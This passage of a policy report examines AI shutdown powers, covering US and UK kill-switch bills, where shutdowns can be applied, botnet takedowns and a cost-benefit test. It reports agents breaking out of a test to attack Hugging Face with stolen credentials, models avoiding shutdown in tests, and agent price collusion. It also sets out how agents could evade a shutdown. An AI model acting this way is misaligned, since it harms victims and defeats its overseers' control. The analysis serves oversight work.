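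The wording could be read another way. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out of it. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and that the agents were still trying to complete a test when they attacked. An authority should not have to settle that dispute during an attack.

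Broadband Breakfast points to another problem, which is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. This obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because the requirement to offer a system to others appears in the definition of a covered company, not of a covered technology. If OpenAI qualified because of its public products, the Secretary could argue that an incident involving any of its sufficiently expensive models counts. OpenAI would answer that the company must offer the same technology that caused the incident. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence that extends the bill to a covered company's internal models.

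Even a law that clearly applied might not have helped in time, because the bill's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, when its staff found the stolen credentials, its report would have been due on 4 August, after it had shut down the models. If the June alert counted as awareness, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

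The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could act before an incident, and the power could reach models still in development. It would not help against a price cartel, and the Secretary might have struggled to describe the danger to Hugging Face as catastrophic.

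### Acting first and hearing the company afterwards

The US Constitution bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing first. Courts make exceptions for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt a dangerous mine immediately. The Court relied partly on the law's objective criteria and on prompt hearings afterwards, including a right to a decision on temporary relief within five days.

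The AI Kill Switch Act similarly gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the company must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied, so a company could lose without anyone having considered its arguments. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The bill's criteria are also less objective than they should be, since officials and engineers can disagree about which goals a developer intended.

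The bill gives these rights of appeal only to the company that receives the order. That could be a serious omission, because in June the company decided not to sue and a customer did. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may accept a weakly justified order. A hospital or software firm that loses access has a strong reason to contest the order, but the bill gives it no clear way to do so.

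The bill would still offer more protection than the June order did. Anthropic received a letter with little explanation, while the bill requires a finding that an incident occurred, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But the bill would not take away Commerce's export powers, and it would probably not have applied to Fable in June, because a model that repairs code at a user's request has not escaped anyone's control. The government could therefore use whichever power was more convenient.

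### The arguments for and against the bill

Lieu, the bill's main sponsor, argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as financial transactions and cyber operations. He wants every powerful system to have an off-switch, and the government to have "clear authority and process" to use it. He has cited Mythos and Fable as evidence that the law has fallen behind. The June order strengthens his case for a defined process, regardless of how serious the danger that prompted it was.

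Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, disagrees in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He says that by most accounts the Hugging Face agents did what they were told, and that this does not call for a government kill switch. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues, published about a month later, found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, which undermines his description.

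Thierer's doubt that the government could act quickly enough is better supported, since OpenAI already had an off-switch and did not realise it should use it. He also worries about a "false baseline of safety", in which companies satisfy the official requirement and stop competing to do better. A rule that requires inspection of the off-switch but not of the monitoring could have that effect.

He also warns that officials would be more likely to misuse the power than to use it well. The doubts about the Anthropic order lend this warning some weight, though they count against vague powers at least as much as against a bill with stated conditions. Thierer sees First Amendment problems in letting officials switch off any information system. Opponents of a 2010 proposal for an emergency internet shutoff switch raised similar concerns, and its supporters eventually dropped it. An order suspending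 one account would raise much smaller First Amendment problems than an order shutting down a model that millions of people use. He also says American developers could lose ground because American law does not govern Chinese systems.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring. He says that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that the debate shows how "nontechnical" some people are (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). This only partly answers Lieu, because a law requiring companies to keep an off-switch is most useful while off-switches still work. But OpenAI's experience supports Gates on monitoring.

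### The British amendments

In Britain, Sobel tried to add his proposed shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament) would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an AI security or operational emergency. Ministers would not have these powers until they made those regulations.

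According to Computer Weekly, 11 MPs supported the proposal. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and practise for emergencies. After a shutdown, they would have to reduce the risk and start monitoring for incidents before resuming. The government would give as much notice as possible so that an operator could go to the High Court. This protects operators better than the American plan to act first and hear objections later, but notice is hard to give when agents are already breaking into a system.

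Sobel's clause would probably not cover ordinary price collusion, since he and his supporters have in mind threats to life, essential services and national security. It would fit an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than the American bill does if the agents ran in a British data centre and threatened something important enough. The clause applies to the place where a system runs, regardless of how much the system cost to train, whether the developer sells it, or how much revenue it earns. But the intrusion at Hugging Face did limited damage, and ministers might not have recognised an emergency in time.

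The bill went from the Commons to the House of Lords on 17 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. There Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea with his own amendment. He called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He wanted ministers to use it only as a last resort, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. If agents colluded, the amendment would raise much the same questions as Sobel's clause. It would obviously apply to a runaway group attacking the power grid, but less obviously to a retail cartel.

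The UK government rejected the "kill switch" idea in September. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model at home would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces the statement and also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said British people would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems built in the United States.

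That is a good objection to treating a British switch as protection against every dangerous model in the world, but a local shutdown could still help stop agents that are attacking a hospital from a British data centre, even if the same model remained available abroad. According to Mondaq, the bill brings independent data centres of at least one megawatt under regulation and lets a minister direct regulated companies to act against national-security risks. Such a direction would override other regulatory requirements. A minister might be able to use it to make a data centre disconnect a customer, although the power does not mention AI.

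In early September, ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would decide the details after consulting the industry.

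Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment gives the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Companies that refuse could face sanctions. The amendment could apply to a foreign developer if, for instance, an energy company or data centre in Britain relies on its model. Smith objects that the government added such wide powers at the last substantive stage, leaving Parliament little time to examine them.

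The government's choice makes some sense after Hugging Face, because inspections could help officials find colluding agents and establish who runs them. But inspectors could not order a company to shut the agents down, so if the agents were still active, ministers would have to rely on the general power to issue national-security directions or on the company's cooperation.

### Where the bills stand

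At the start of December 2026, none of the American bills had become law.

| Proposal | Main power or duty | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Homeland Security could order restrictions or a shutdown after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Commerce could suspend or restrict development in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk | No hearing by mid-September; a sponsor outlined changes on 19 November, without new bill text |
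| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers would have to build in a way for people to shut systems down | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidelines for tracking agents and revoking their access; no power to order a shutdown | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| Sobel's amendment | British ministers could acquire powers to shut down data centres or AI systems | The government did not endorse it |
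| Clement-Jones's amendment | Similar emergency powers | Opposed by the government in September |
| Sobel's separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | A ban on developing superintelligent AI | Presented on 8 September without government support |
| UK government's amendment | Inspection and testing of AI companies | Tabled on 19 October, with debate due a week later |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current term ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November and said the wider package of AI bills could reach the House floor in December. One obstacle is a dispute over whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws or only set a minimum.

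Prospects for Lieu's bill may improve in January. The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership. But Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everybody voted and every Democrat supported the bill, Lieu would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

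## What a shutdown reaches, from one account to a data centre

Carrying out a shutdown order can mean anything from disabling one account to switching off a data centre. The order fails if important copies of the AI system keep running elsewhere.

Suppose investigators find that the three retailers' agents in the coffee-machine example have been sending each other their pricing plans. The vendor also serves 200 other shops. It runs the harness on rented cloud machines and buys access to a hosted model, which stays on the model developer's computers. Somebody could intervene at seven points. The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from when the company concerned decides to act, so they leave out the investigation and any legal challenge.

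| Intervention | Who must act | Time needed | What stops | What can continue | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an agent's credentials | The operator, or the website that issued them | Minutes to about an hour | The agent's access to one service | The agent, using any other credentials it has | Anyone who shares the password |
| Close a customer's account | The developer or a reseller | Minutes | The customer's use of models through that account | The same plan on another company's model | The customer's own clients |
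| Withdraw a model version | The developer | Minutes to days | Every instance the developer hosts | Other versions, and copies held elsewhere | Everyone who uses that version |
| Cut computing capacity | The developer or compute provider | Minutes | Part of the work | The agents, but more slowly | Others who share the capacity |
| Suspend a cloud customer | The compute provider | Minutes to hours | Everything the customer runs there | Copies with other providers | Users of the customer's other services |
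| Cut a data centre's power | The data centre's owner | Minutes with the staff's help, otherwise possibly days | Every machine in the building | Copies in other buildings | Every other tenant |
| Block network traffic | Internet providers | Hours to days | Ordinary access through the blocked connection | Agents that don't need that connection, and users who get around the block | Other services at the same address |

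### How precise each intervention is

Telling the agents to stop is the gentlest approach, but an authority should rely on a control outside the model, because some models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests.

Revoking credentials is precise if each agent has its own. The retailers' websites could lock out three agents without affecting the other 200 shops. If the vendor uses one password for all its customers, cancelling it affects all 203. Many services also exchange a password for a temporary pass, often valid for about an hour, and accept the pass until it expires even if the password is cancelled. An agent that has stolen several credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July, can switch to another.

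Retailers may be unable to stop the agents they rent. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, describes companies asking AI vendors for contract clauses that work like a kill switch. These companies can't shut the software down themselves because it no longer runs on their premises. Large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on AI functions in its products. A kill-switch clause lets a retailer demand a shutdown, but the vendor still has to carry it out.

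The model's developer could close the vendor's account within minutes. But developers often sell their models through cloud companies too, so the vendor might have a second account with one of them. The vendor could also connect its harness to a different model and continue from the saved record.

How quickly a developer can withdraw a model version depends largely on how well it tracks the copies. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply with the June order. OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every model in the family behind the Hugging Face attack.

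Slowing a system down, one of the milder steps in the AI Kill Switch Act, affects collusion that needs many requests far more than collusion that needs few. Suppose a developer limits an account to 100 requests an hour. If 1,200 agents on that account had each been making one request a minute, their total would fall from 72,000 requests an hour to 100. Three pricing agents that each make a few requests an hour could keep colluding as before.

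Suspending the vendor's cloud account stops all the agents the vendor runs there, along with anything else on the same machines. The cloud company should turn off the machines but preserve their disks, because deleting them could destroy the record of what the agents told each other.

Cutting off grid power doesn't immediately shut down a data centre, because batteries and diesel generators keep it running, often with enough fuel for a day or more. An authority would need the data centre's staff to switch the machines off, or would have to stop the generators as well. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so another site may take over the work. The weights also remain on the disks and can be used again when the power returns.

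Blocking network traffic can easily disrupt services that were not the target, because unrelated services often share an address. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system mistakenly blocked an address that Google Drive used for downloads, and many Italians could not download their files for several hours.

### What is left after the agents stop

Stopping a pricing agent does not lower the price it has set. The three retailers would keep charging $115 for the coffee machine until somebody changed the price. An agent that can run code might also have handed its work to other software, such as a short program that copies a rival's price every hour. That program would keep running after the developer withdrew the model. Payments the agent had already scheduled would also go through unless the bank stopped them. An order should therefore require the operator to switch off the agent, look for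 any software and scheduled payments it left behind, and set prices independently.

Weights are also quick to copy. The 7-billion-parameter model that colluded in the certification experiment takes up about 14 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, copying it takes

14 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 112 seconds.

The full version of DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, most stored in one byte each, and would take about an hour and a half. Running it takes around 700 gigabytes of fast memory. Few people own machines with that much, but many companies rent them out.

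Developers guard their private weights, so an agent's misbehaviour does not by itself mean that a copy has escaped. But if somebody has taken a copy, withdrawing the original does not affect that copy.

### One host or thousands of operators

When a single company hosts a model, one order can stop every instance, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way, so an authority would have to find each operator and order it to shut the model down.

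Even a very good search would probably miss somebody. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all of 50 copies is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

With 500 copies, the chance of finding them all is below 1%, and investigators miss five on average. In real searches, the chances of finding each copy are not independent, because one cloud company's records might reveal hundreds of copies, while a careful operator might evade every method the investigators use.

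However, the authority may not need to find every copy of the model. A retailer has an address and wants customers to find it, so an authority can order it to stop coordinating prices, whichever model it uses. Open weights therefore make little difference to stopping an ordinary retail cartel. They matter much more if the operators are hiding or the agents run on hijacked computers, because the authority may then know which model is involved but not who should receive the order.

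Trying to suppress an entire open-weight model would also harm people who use it lawfully, as Hugging Face's own defenders did in July.

### Orders that cross a border

Many laws are written to bind foreign companies. The EU AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world that put their models on the EU market, and both EU and US competition law can cover agreements made abroad that affect competition at home. But an authority usually cannot enforce its orders in another country, and it cannot send its own officers into a data centre there. It can still fine the foreign company, try to seize its local assets or restrict its access to the market.

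The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. Freely licensed open-weight models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. Many of the models that are hardest to recall may therefore have no EU representative to receive an order.

Another country's courts may also block enforcement of an order. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of that order in the United States. The June order against Anthropic caused no such conflict because an American company was obeying its own government.

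Governments cooperate more readily on gathering evidence than on shutting systems down. Under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with about 80 member countries, each member keeps a 24-hour contact point and can ask other members to preserve computer data quickly. Russia and China have not joined. American and EU competition authorities can ask each other to act against anti-competitive conduct, but either side can refuse. Neither arrangement obliges a country to switch off an AI system at another country's request.

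### Italy's blocks of ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy to comply with an order from the country's data-protection authority, but the service kept running elsewhere, and Italians could still reach it by making their internet traffic appear to come from another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, showed a significant increase in the use of tools for getting around such blocks.

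The effect on programmers is less clear than that first result suggests. A later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, by the same researchers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The increase in circumvention matters more for a shutdown order. Programmers are unusually good at getting around blocks, but people who run groups of AI agents presumably are too.

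On 30 January 2025, the Italian authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. In reply to the authority's questions, DeepSeek had claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By the time of the order, its app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so Italians could still run the model on their own machines or through another company's servers. The order still served the authority's purpose, because those copies did not send users' data to DeepSeek. But if the authority had been worried about what the model itself might do, stopping DeepSeek's service would have achieved much less.

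### What police have learned from botnets

Police have long experience stopping unwanted software that runs on many people's computers at once. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Emotet, one of the largest, spread mainly through email attachments and then installed other malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes a 2017 infection that disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million. The district's call to the FBI helped start the American investigation.

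Foreign police, working with the FBI, later gained access to Emotet's servers abroad. They identified about 1.6 million computers that Emotet appeared to have infected between April 2020 and January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. They then replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers were due to download as a routine Emotet update. The file prevented the criminals from communicating with those computers.

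The operation also depended on many companies and countries. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries whose authorities worked together. The FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies, and authorities in over 50 countries, about other compromised machines. Researchers worked out which control servers the criminals still held, and network operators blocked them. SC Media reported that the number of active control servers fell from more than 100 to zero on 26 January 2021. Three months later, German police used the captured infrastructure to uninstall the remaining copies, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

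Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, when the TrickBot malware began installing it. In earlier years, Emotet had often installed TrickBot. The January police file had cut computers off from Emotet but had not removed other malware, although the TrickBot infections that revived Emotet may have begun after the takedown. Similarly, switching off one group of agents may achieve little if software they installed can bring them back.

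### Deleting PlugX under Rule 41

In 2024, the FBI used a US court rule to delete a version of PlugX, a program that the Chinese state-sponsored group Mustang Panda used to steal files. U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains how the operation worked:

1. Each infected computer tried to contact a single server, whose address was written into the malware. French police gained access to that server.
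2. The malware already contained a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate files.
3. The FBI asked a magistrate in Pennsylvania for a warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B). This rule lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers in five or more federal districts if somebody has damaged them without authorisation.
4. When an infected computer contacted the server, the investigators requested its internet address. If the address was American, they sent the delete command.
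5. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI kept renewing it. The FBI delayed telling the owners, because early publicity could have prompted the hackers to change the malware.

The operation ran from 28 August 2024 to 3 January 2025. It removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers under nine warrants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports separate clean-ups in ten countries, which targeted 5,539 internet addresses.

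At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses, so the FBI did not necessarily miss nine out of ten computers. Some computers were still infected in December 2024, when the FBI applied for its last warrant. The operation could not clean a computer that never contacted the server during those four months. PlugX also spread through USB drives, so an infected drive could reinfect a cleaned computer.

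Officials could use a similar warrant against AI agents that had broken into other people's computers, but Rule 41(b)(6)(B) would not let them delete the retailers' agents from machines the vendor had lawfully rented. AI agents may also have no central server for the police to take over and no built-in delete command. Most copies of an open-weight model belong to people who chose to install it, whereas nobody wants PlugX on their computer.

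### How botnets come back

Botnet operators have adapted to takedowns. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). A new version of Kimwolf had already been running for a month. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* explains that the new version finds its control server through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record stored on thousands of computers. Police therefore have no company to serve with an order and no domain name to seize. If the directory fails, the malware uses a hidden address on Tor.

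Researchers traced the new version's control servers to a network registered in Saint Petersburg. It is unclear whether the people behind earlier versions also made this one. In May, police arrested a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf, but an arrest does not stop software that other people can operate.

Other operations have had better results, at least for a while. In April 2026, the FBI reset hijacked routers that Russian military intelligence was using to steal passwords. The operation covered only the American part of the network, and owners can reverse the changes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. A researcher at Black Lotus Labs told CyberScoop that "the campaign has ceased". But CyberScoop's *Inside the FBI’s router takedown that cut off APT28’s ‘tremendous access’* counts this as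 the fourth such American operation against Russian government hackers since 2018. The FBI's cyber chief acknowledged that the hackers had kept changing their methods.

A takedown can also come years after the harm begins. In November, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that investigators had removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers. The malware had been infecting computers since 2018, and attackers had used it against at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million.

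### If the agents had spread everywhere

A much more extreme scenario is an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three options the United States might be able to use at short notice without waiting for other countries, and finds serious weaknesses in all of them.

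One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, because the resulting electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics. The strongest pulse, about 50,000 volts per metre, would induce 500 volts in an unshielded wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength. Each explosion would also expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to more than three quarters of the peak field. To cover a tenth of the world's land, a government would need

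0.10 × 150,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Other nuclear powers could mistake this for an attack and retaliate. The pulses might also cripple the electricity grid, leaving people less able to respond than the AI, which might have shielded equipment or backups.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate, but would not delete the AI. Large network operators constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. To force them to do this, the US government would have to take control of many foreign companies at the same time.

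It might find it easier to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of them. But other computers keep copies of the records, so many names would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and many undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite connections would remain. People would then have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

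The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue system. Some would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs, while others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this more promising, but the programs do not exist yet. A program that acted freely enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

He excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably work better when authorities can identify specific targets. His findings therefore have little bearing on the vendor's pricing agents, or on the July attack, in which OpenAI could stop its own runs. He argues that for agents that have spread more widely, governments need to plan with their partners before a crisis, so that each can act quickly on its own territory.

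## When a shutdown is justified: error, damage and milder measures

Even an order that reaches every copy of a system can do more harm than it prevents. The authority has to decide before it knows whether its suspicion is correct, and innocent users lose the service either way. A simple rule is to order a shutdown only if

p × e × H > C.

Here p is the probability that the suspicion is correct, H is the harm still to come if nobody acts, e is the share of H that the order would prevent, and C is the damage the shutdown would do to everyone who relies on the system.

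Suppose p is 0.15, roughly the share of flagged groups that were colluding in the earlier monitoring example, and e is 0.6 because some copies would keep running. Then p × e is 0.09, so H must be more than about 11 times C. An outage that costs $1 million is worth ordering only if the agents would otherwise do more than about $11 million of further damage. If a second test raises p to 0.77, the threshold falls to about 2.2 times C.

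Investigating first therefore raises p, but it also shrinks H, because a shutdown cannot undo past harm. Whether to wait depends on how quickly the harm accumulates. In the invented cases below, the agents would do $50 million of damage in total and a shutdown costs $3 million. The second test has an 18% chance of confirming the suspicion, and if it doesn't, the authority leaves the agents alone.

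| Case | Expected net benefit of acting at once | Expected net benefit of waiting for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel costing $1 million a week for 50 weeks; the test takes five weeks | $1.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Attack costing $10 million a day for five days; the test takes four days | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |

The attack on Hugging Face was more like the second case. About 60% of the actions that investigators reconstructed took place on the first day.

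An authority should also apply the rule to narrower orders. Suppose the three retailers in the coffee-machine example sell 1,000 machines a day in total and overcharge by $15 on each, so customers overpay by $15,000 a day. Making the retailers set their prices by hand costs each of them $500 a day, or $1,500 in total. If p is 0.15 and e is 0.9, the order prevents an expected $2,025 of overcharges a day, so it is just worth imposing. Suspending the vendor's whole service would affect all 203 shops and cost $101,500 a day, far more than the overcharge, so it would be a mistake even if the authority were certain of the collusion.

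These figures count the whole overcharge as harm. An economist who gave the shops' gains the same weight as the customers' losses would get a much lower H, because most of an overcharge is money that moves from customers to shops.

### What outages have cost

The best available evidence on C comes from failures of cloud and office software. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and calendar service failed, disrupting Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot for more than a day. The advisory firm Anderson Economic Group estimated the cost at about $7 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). This is about $17 for each of the roughly 420 million people affected. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that British police forces could not receive online crime reports and that pharmacists warned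 of delays to prescriptions.

Insurers expected to pay much less, between $300 million and $500 million, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft restores services after global outage hits Outlook and Teams* (2026). Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026) explains part of the gap. Some policies cover only malicious attacks, and others pay only after an outage has lasted four hours for a small firm or at least 12 for a large one. Companies also have to prove lost profits or extra expenses. It can be hard to tell whether an outage or a shutdown order made a company lose revenue or only receive it later, but the difference matters because postponing a day's work costs much less than destroying it.

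TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026* and International Business Times' *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* give estimates for earlier outages.

| Event | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies | TechTarget |
| Amazon Web Services outage, October 2025 | $38 million to $581 million | Direct losses | International Business Times |
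| Government-ordered internet shutdowns in 28 countries, 2025 | $19.7 billion | The global economy | International Business Times |
| Microsoft outage, November 2026 | About $7 billion | Employers and users worldwide | CBS News |
| US halt to flights, 13 November 2026 | $1.9 billion | Losses from the disruption | CBS News |

The highest estimate of the Amazon outage's cost is 15 times the lowest. An official who has to predict the cost of an outage will be even less certain than analysts who estimate it afterwards. The official should therefore use a range for C and be wary of an order that passes the test only at the low end of that range.

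None of these figures measures the loss of an AI model alone. The reports of harm after the June order against Anthropic are individual accounts, such as a legal technology company's loss of access. Outages in general are becoming more expensive. Help Net Security's *Downtime has become a $600 billion business problem* (2026) cites a survey by Splunk, which sells monitoring software and so benefits from a high estimate. The survey puts the annual cost of downtime for 2,000 of the world's largest companies at $600 billion, 50% more than two years earlier. Downtime caused by outside suppliers rose from 24% to 63%.

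AI agents are likely to add to this dependence. *Institutional AI* cites a 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. A hospital that uses a model only to draft letters can manage without it for a day. If the model also decides which patients are seen first, and staff are out of practice at doing this themselves, an outage could endanger patients. Banks that rely on agents to check payments for fraud would have to delay the payments or let them through unchecked. A software company might have nobody on staff who understands the code its agents wrote.

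As this reliance grows, an authority needs stronger proof to justify a shutdown. If H is $20 million and e is 0.6, a shutdown that costs $1 million is justified when p is above about 8%. If the shutdown costs $3 million, p has to be above 25%.

Preparation can lower C. Business Standard notes that organisations running Microsoft's services on their own servers fared somewhat better in November. Regulators could require hospitals and banks to practise working without their usual model or to keep a second supplier. But making it easy to switch models also helps colluding agents continue after a shutdown, so this preparation can lower e as well as C.

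### Objections to the rule

For the most serious harms, nobody has a reliable figure for p, but an authority can work out how high p must be to justify a shutdown. If a shutdown costs $7 billion, as the Microsoft outage did, and could prevent 60% of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it is worth ordering if p is above about 1.2%. This threshold doesn't settle the decision if one expert puts p at 10% and another at 0.01%.

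Avoiding the worst outcome is not a sufficient reason to order the shutdown, because somebody can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to justify any order, and switching off systems that hospitals depend on has its own worst case. A short pause is a better response to this uncertainty, because it usually does less damage and gives investigators time to check the suspicion. But the pause must be able to work. If the agents have already spread around the world, e may be close to zero, and a futile order is not worthwhile, however large H is.

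One objection is that shutdowns are unfair because they often harm people they don't protect. In 100 cases that only just pass the test at p = 0.15, the victims of 15 groups of agents benefit, while bystanders lose their service in all 100. An authority could give bystanders' losses extra weight. Counting them double would raise the required H from 11 to 22 times C. The authority could also exempt hospitals from the order or compensate innocent customers from public funds. Compensation seems fairest, and it would also make the government bear the cost of its mistakes.

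Officials may also use the power for their own purposes. *閉鎖、停電、紛争* (Belson, 2026), a review of internet disruptions for the network company Cloudflare, describes how Uganda cut off public internet access two days before its January 2026 presidential election. The regulator reportedly said it wanted to curb misinformation and electoral fraud. Access partly returned once the incumbent had won, and fully on 26 January. Uganda had done the same in its 2021 election. An official with self-serving motives can claim that p and H are high, so the rule protects nobody unless a court or another independent body checks the figures.

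The opposite danger is that officials hesitate. Everyone can see the outage if they stop a harmless system, but if they wait and the system does damage, they can say the evidence was unclear. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a much easier decision in June and still let a test run, though they could have paused it without cutting off any customers. A law could require officials to record their reasons for not acting on a serious alarm, and could make each shutdown order expire after a few days unless a court extends it. Officials would then have less reason to fear issuing an order by mistake and less room to abuse their power.

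### Whether the threat deters operators or agents

The rule considers one case at a time, but a shutdown may also discourage other operators from letting their agents collude. Counting this benefit would justify some orders that fail the basic test. *Institutional AI* gives a condition for deterrence. Write q for the chance of punishment in a given round, S for the loss it causes and G for the extra profit from colluding in that round. Collusion does not pay if

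q × S ≥ G.

In the earlier two-shop example, collusion earns each shop an extra $11.45 per round. If q is 10%, the punishment must cost the shop at least $114.50, which is about five rounds of competitive profit. Making a shop set its prices by hand for a round or two would cost it much less, so an authority relying on deterrence would also need fines.

Mistaken punishments weaken deterrence, because a shop that expects to lose its agent whether or not it colludes has no reason to stop. The relevant q is therefore a guilty shop's chance of punishment minus an innocent shop's. The threat also has to be credible. Few developers would believe that a government would withdraw a model that hospitals depend on because shops had colluded on the price of coffee machines. A threat to suspend one retailer's pricing agent is much more credible.

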